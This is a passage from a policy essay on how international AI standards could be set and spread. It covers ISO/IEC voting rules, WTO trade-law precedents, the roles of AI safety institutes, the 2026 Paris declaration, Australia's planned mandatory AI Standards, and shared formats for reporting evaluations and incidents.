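Cihon argued in 2019 that international standards could help coordinate AI development because they influence national policies, international institutions and companies, even though nongovernmental organisations write them. These standards can spread through trade rules, treaties, government purchasing and multinational companies.

Multinational companies spread standards across borders because it is easier to train staff in one procedure than in several. If a large market requires a particular containment test, a developer with laboratories in London, Toronto and San Francisco may adopt it in all of them, including in countries with no such rule. The EU's legal route relies partly on this practice. Standards in government contracts also cross borders, because they apply to bidders from any country.

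A treaty can give a standard more authority. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety names the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an international food standards body, as a source of standards on which countries should base their rules. A country that sets a stricter limit than Codex, such as for cadmium in rice, may have to justify it scientifically to its trading partners, although Codex itself can't fine exporters who exceed its limits. No treaty gives an AI standards body similar authority.

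### What trade law adds

For most other products, the relevant treaty is the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which aims to stop countries from using product rules to shut out foreign goods. It requires members to base product regulations on international standards, except where those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety or national security. If a regulation pursues such an aim and follows an international standard, the WTO presumes that it doesn't restrict trade unnecessarily.

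The EU, for example, allowed preserved fish to be labelled "sardines" only if they belonged to one species common in European waters. A Codex standard allowed other species to use the name with a qualifier, such as the country of origin. Peru, which sold a Pacific species, complained to the WTO, whose appeal judges ruled against the EU in 2002 because it had not based its rule on the Codex standard.

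An international AI standard could therefore protect a cautious government from trade complaints. But a weak standard could make a stricter national rule harder to defend, since the government would have to explain why the standard was inadequate for the government's purpose. The agreement still lets countries choose their own level of protection, so a government with evidence that a standard missed serious dangers would have a good defense.

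Trade law may have less influence on AI than on physical goods. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers goods, but a model that customers reach over the internet may count as a service. A separate treaty covers services, and it gives international standards less weight. Enforcement is also uncertain, because the WTO's appeal body stopped functioning in December 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

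A document doesn't count as an international standard just because several countries agree on it. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, Mexico relied on a definition of "dolphin-safe" from an international programme. The appeal judges didn't accept the definition as an international standard, because new countries could join the programme only by invitation. An AI standard written by a few allied governments would probably have the same problem.

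### One country, one vote

The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI is much more open, and America's vote there counts as much as Rwanda's. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions don't count, and a country that votes against has to give technical reasons.

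If all 45 participating countries voted and nobody else did, twelve votes against would be enough to block a draft, even if the other 33 (73%) supported it. The United States and China could not block a draft with their two votes alone. In practice, both have more influence than their votes give them, because they can send many experts to the working groups that write the drafts.

China has taken part in the committee since its first meeting, held in Beijing in 2018. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) reports that a Chinese government research academy has worked on domestic standards for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and content security. China has also drafted a standard that lists tests a generative model must pass before its developer can register it. American officials have been suspicious of China's role in international standards,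 partly because China has used its Belt and Road infrastructure programme to promote standards that favour it.

The same paper still considers ISO and IEC a more promising place for AI standards than the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Critics say the union's loose procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and some large American companies have stopped taking part.

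ISO and IEC respond to proposals from their members, so the committee will write a standard on containing AI agents only if a national body proposes one and enough others support it. Committees typically revise a standard only every five years, though they can start sooner. Most national bodies are general standards organisations that rely on domestic companies for advice about advanced AI, which gives those companies a chance to shape their country's position.

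### Three roles for the safety institutes

Government AI safety institutes could supply some of the missing expertise. They test models themselves, work with one another and don't depend on income from selling documents. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* compares three groups through which they could work, and rates each on how quickly it could respond, how legitimate it would seem and how much expertise it has.

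| Group | Speed | Trust and reach | Expertise | Suitable work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration: ten countries, including the US, Britain and Japan, and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds and shared tests |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A globally inclusive group, working through the ISO and IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Vocabulary, and standards that help systems work together |

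The Seoul group could move quickly because its members are few and fairly like-minded. But other countries, especially China, might reject its standards as the work of a rich countries' club. The group could later submit its standards to the ISO and IEC committee, which would also give them a better claim to count as international standards under trade law. This would bring back some of the delay, but members could use the standards while they waited.

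The US and China could agree on fewer subjects, but an agreement between them would cover most of the leading developers. The paper suggests incident response plans because these would help each side trust the other. China may not want to join a forum full of American allies, so the two governments might have to negotiate alone. Everyone else would then have to accept standards that the two rivals had written in private.

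Some Chinese institutions have publicly supported cooperation of this kind. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for countries to report incidents jointly and to coordinate their evaluations so that the results are comparable. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Contributors came from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and the British Standards Institution. The report doesn't represent any government's position and doesn't cover military AI, where mistrust is probably greatest.

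A safety institute would have the smallest role in the inclusive group, where each country has only one representative body. The institute would have to advise that body or get an expert nominated to a working group. It could still make a difference, because a national delegation that hears from its own government's testers depends less on companies.

The paper treats these groups as complements and mostly matches them to sensible subjects. But the Seoul group's main task looks the hardest because, even if its members share values, they still lack evidence about which test scores are dangerous.

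### The Paris declaration

The Paris call for AI safety and security, dated 9 November 2026, has signatories from across these groups, but the list is not settled. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments and ten companies and described the declaration as still open to new endorsements. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting Sakana AI.

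The signatories promised common technical standards that would support a shared framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings from their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold test methods and results. Developers promised to put in place ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use. That could cover a training run like the one that reached Australia, which most product rules would not cover.

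Developers and governments also committed to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. The effect of this commitment depends on what those authorities do. If a country's government has recognised no standard for frontier models, a company there can keep the commitment without changing anything.

The bigger weakness is that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, although Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, took part in the meeting. Even the longer Dutch list includes only four of the eleven Seoul signatories: Britain, Canada, France and Japan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign, so the declaration covers some leading American developers but not the government best placed to regulate them.

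The French presidency announced no timetable, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The British government hopes to advance international standards when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. That would bring in the US and China, but it would also give both countries, which didn't sign in Paris, a say in the wording.

### Australia acts alone

Australia announced its plan for mandatory "AI Standards" the day after the Paris meeting. Every frontier AI company that wants to operate there would have to secure its models throughout development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish a safety framework and adapt as standards change. The planned regulator would get technical help from Australia's AI Safety Institute.

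Most of the terms that would decide how strict the law is don't yet have definitions. The government hasn't set the threshold for which companies the law covers, which could depend on computing power, capability or revenue. Piper Alderman points out that it also hasn't defined a "serious risk", a notifiable "incident" or "rapidly", or decided how much access evaluators would get. Nobody knows how large the penalties would be, whether they would apply to directors, or when the law would start. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's weekly digest, *Australia passes its Digital Duty of Care law* (2026), cites a report that draft laws should appear early in 2027.

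These gaps matter more for a small market than for a large one. If Australia defined an incident differently from California and the EU, Alder would have to maintain a separate reporting system for a market that provides 2% of its revenue. Some developers might delay their Australian launches instead. Australia can reduce this risk by using definitions that companies already follow elsewhere.

A parliamentary committee has suggested a similar approach to evaluations. It wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to laboratories, which would be difficult for Australia to arrange in California. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that the committee suggested companies training models abroad could meet the requirements through the international network of safety institutes. For example, an evaluator from the British institute might examine Alder's training run and share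 the result with the Australian regulator. Australia would get a deeper inspection than it could easily obtain alone, but it would have to trust another country's inspectors and accept whatever access Alder gave them.

This arrangement would work with any shared method of evaluation, whoever writes it. The US-led body Hassabis proposed could supply one, though other governments might be reluctant to rely on it.

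### Common forms without common limits

Countries can share evidence about a model even if they disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose Alder's model completes 80 of 200 intrusion exercises. One country requires a full review for more than 60 completed exercises, and another for more than 100. If both accept the same report, with the number of attempts, the computing power and the state of the safeguards recorded in a common format, Alder tests the model once and each government applies its own limit. Without that format, one government might ask for results after five attempts and the other after fifty, and neither could use the other's data.

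Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) similarly propose in *Position* that each AI system carry a "nutrition label", a file in a fixed format that software can read and compare. Their precedent is the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. It spread without a treaty because an American executive order and later purchasing rules required it.

The label Wasi and colleagues propose covers bias, energy use and the origin of training data, so a regulator couldn't use it to judge whether a model can break into a hospital's network. But because the design is modular, a standards body could add a section on cyber tests. They also warn that established companies can turn a standard into a trade barrier, for example by tying it to their own software, and they want the format to be open and cheap to use.

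Shared limits also raise the question of who has the democratic authority to set them. In Britain, a parliamentary committee heard that developers use different safety thresholds and judge their own compliance. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains that the committee concluded ministers should decide what risks society accepts, because they answer to Parliament. The committee also wants an international convention. A common format fits both aims because it gives ministers comparable evidence and leaves the decision to them.

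A reporting format can't make a company report on time. In the Australian case, the break-in went unreported for months, and the email address that staff checked once a day can account for only about one day of that delay. A format also can't help a government that has nowhere to receive reports. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

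Critics of international standards argue that rivals can agree only on weak text. The Paris declaration partly supports them. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacks force, and it sets no shared limits on risk. Developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On incidents, the signatories recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which commits nobody to creating one. They agreed on this wording without the American and Chinese governments, whose agreement would probably have been harder to get.

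The objection is strongest against limits on capability. A strict limit puts the greatest burden on the country whose companies are ahead, so that country has a reason to weaken it or stay out. A common reporting form burdens every country about equally, and each gets useful information from the others in return.

Rival governments could still weaken a reporting form by leaving things out. A government that wanted to protect its own developers might accept detailed reporting on models already on sale but refuse to include incidents during training. Australia would then have learned nothing from the form about the break-in at its health website.
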